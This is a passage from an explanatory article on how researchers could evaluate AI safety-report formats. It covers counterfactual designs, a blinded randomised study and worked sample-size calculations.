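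Lane, an economist, proposes borrowing the methods that researchers use to evaluate social programmes. Nobody has yet applied them to standards. They begin with a "theory of change", which states how an intervention is supposed to lead to its goal. For a safety checklist, the steps might be:

- Input: the hours that safety staff spend on it
- Activity: answering the questions and discussing the answers
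- Output: a more complete report
- Outcome: conclusions that follow from the evidence
- Goal: better decisions about releasing models

Researchers who count the criteria a report satisfies are measuring the written report, which may not reflect the quality of the reasoning behind it. Lane calls this danger a lack of "construct validity", meaning that the measure doesn't capture what the researchers want to know.

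Researchers also need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Comparing developers that adopt a checklist with those that don't could mislead, since careful companies may be more likely to adopt it. Lane suggests comparing how the two groups change over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of sound claims rises from 40% to 58% among adopters, and from 42% to 50% among other developers. The adopters improved by 18 points but would probably have improved by 8 anyway, so the estimated effect is 10 points. This assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the checklist, which is doubtful if the adopters were also hiring more safety staff.

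Habli and colleagues add that researchers should test rival explanations of how a format works, including unflattering ones. They sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a safety case with a hazard log and with the documents a detailed industry standard requires. They suggest testing whether a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar braking system but would help with a new self-driving one. If that is right, arguments should be especially useful for AI, where the systems and the risks are new.

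### A study with blinded raters

A randomised study would avoid the problem of careful companies choosing the better format. Researchers could randomly assign each new safety report to either a STREAM-style checklist or a short safety case with defeaters. An editor would then copy out every major claim and the evidence offered for it, in a uniform layout that hides the original format. Three raters would separately judge whether each claim follows from its evidence, and the majority would decide, because one person's ratings of reasoning are unreliable. Afterwards the raters would guess each report's original format, and if they were usually right, the editor had failed to hide it.

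The raters would also need to score how informative each claim is. Otherwise a developer could score highly by writing only that its model "may pose some risk", which follows from almost any evidence and doesn't help readers make decisions.

Suppose 40% of claims are sound with the checklist, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. The 40% is a guess, though not a wild one, since METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind half the claims it rated in 2026. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average, the number of independent claims needed in each group is:

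n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p̄ at 0.475, the first term is 1.96 × 0.706 = 1.384, and the second is 0.84 × 0.698 = 0.587. The square of their sum is 3.88, and dividing that by 0.15² gives about 173 claims per group.

Claims in the same report aren't independent, because the same people wrote them from the same tests. If each report has 20 claims and the correlation between them is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the sample by:

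1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

They now need about 830 claims per group, or 42 reports per group and 84 in total. Rating more claims from each report would hardly help. Even with 100 claims per report, they would need 36 reports per group, and with the same correlation no number of claims could bring this below 35. A correlation of 0.05 would cut the requirement to 17 reports per group, so it would be worth measuring the correlation in a small pilot study first.

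#### Too few developers

If five developers each published six detailed reports a year, collecting 84 would take almost three years. By then the models, the laws and the people writing the reports would have changed. With a more realistic ten reports in each group, the study could reliably detect only a rise from 40% to about 70%. A smaller benefit would probably go unnoticed, and critics might wrongly conclude that the format doesn't work.

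Even 84 reports might not be enough, because reports from the same company resemble one another. Researchers might also have to assign whole companies to a format, since a team that has learned to list defeaters can't easily forget how. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose which three use the new format. If the format had no effect, all three companies using it would still do better than the other three, or all three would do worse, one time in ten. A study of six companies could therefore never reach the 5% level in a two-sided test, however many claims the raters read.

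One solution is to compare the formats within each report. A coin toss could decide whether the biology or cybersecurity section gets the safety case, while the other gets the checklist. Anything that affects the whole report equally, such as a rushed schedule, then cancels out. With ten claims in each format, the study might at best need only about 14 reports in total. It could need more because claims within a section will still resemble one another, and writers may carry habits from one format to the other.

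Researchers could also run the study on practice reports. They could give 84 small teams the records of an invented model and have each team write a report and recommend whether to release the model. Having invented the model, the researchers would know whether it was dangerous and could check the recommendations as well as the reasoning. But the teams would not be under pressure to sell a product or meet a launch date, and that pressure is a large part of what a good format has to withstand.

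Habli and colleagues prefer experiments in principle but expect case studies inside real companies to be more feasible. A researcher could follow one release from the first test to the launch, with access to drafts and meetings. If the safety team wrote down a defeater and reran a test because of it, the researcher would have seen the format change the analysis. One such case couldn't show how often this happens. But a dozen releases in which no defeater led to a new test, a revised claim or a delay would be a good reason to try something else.
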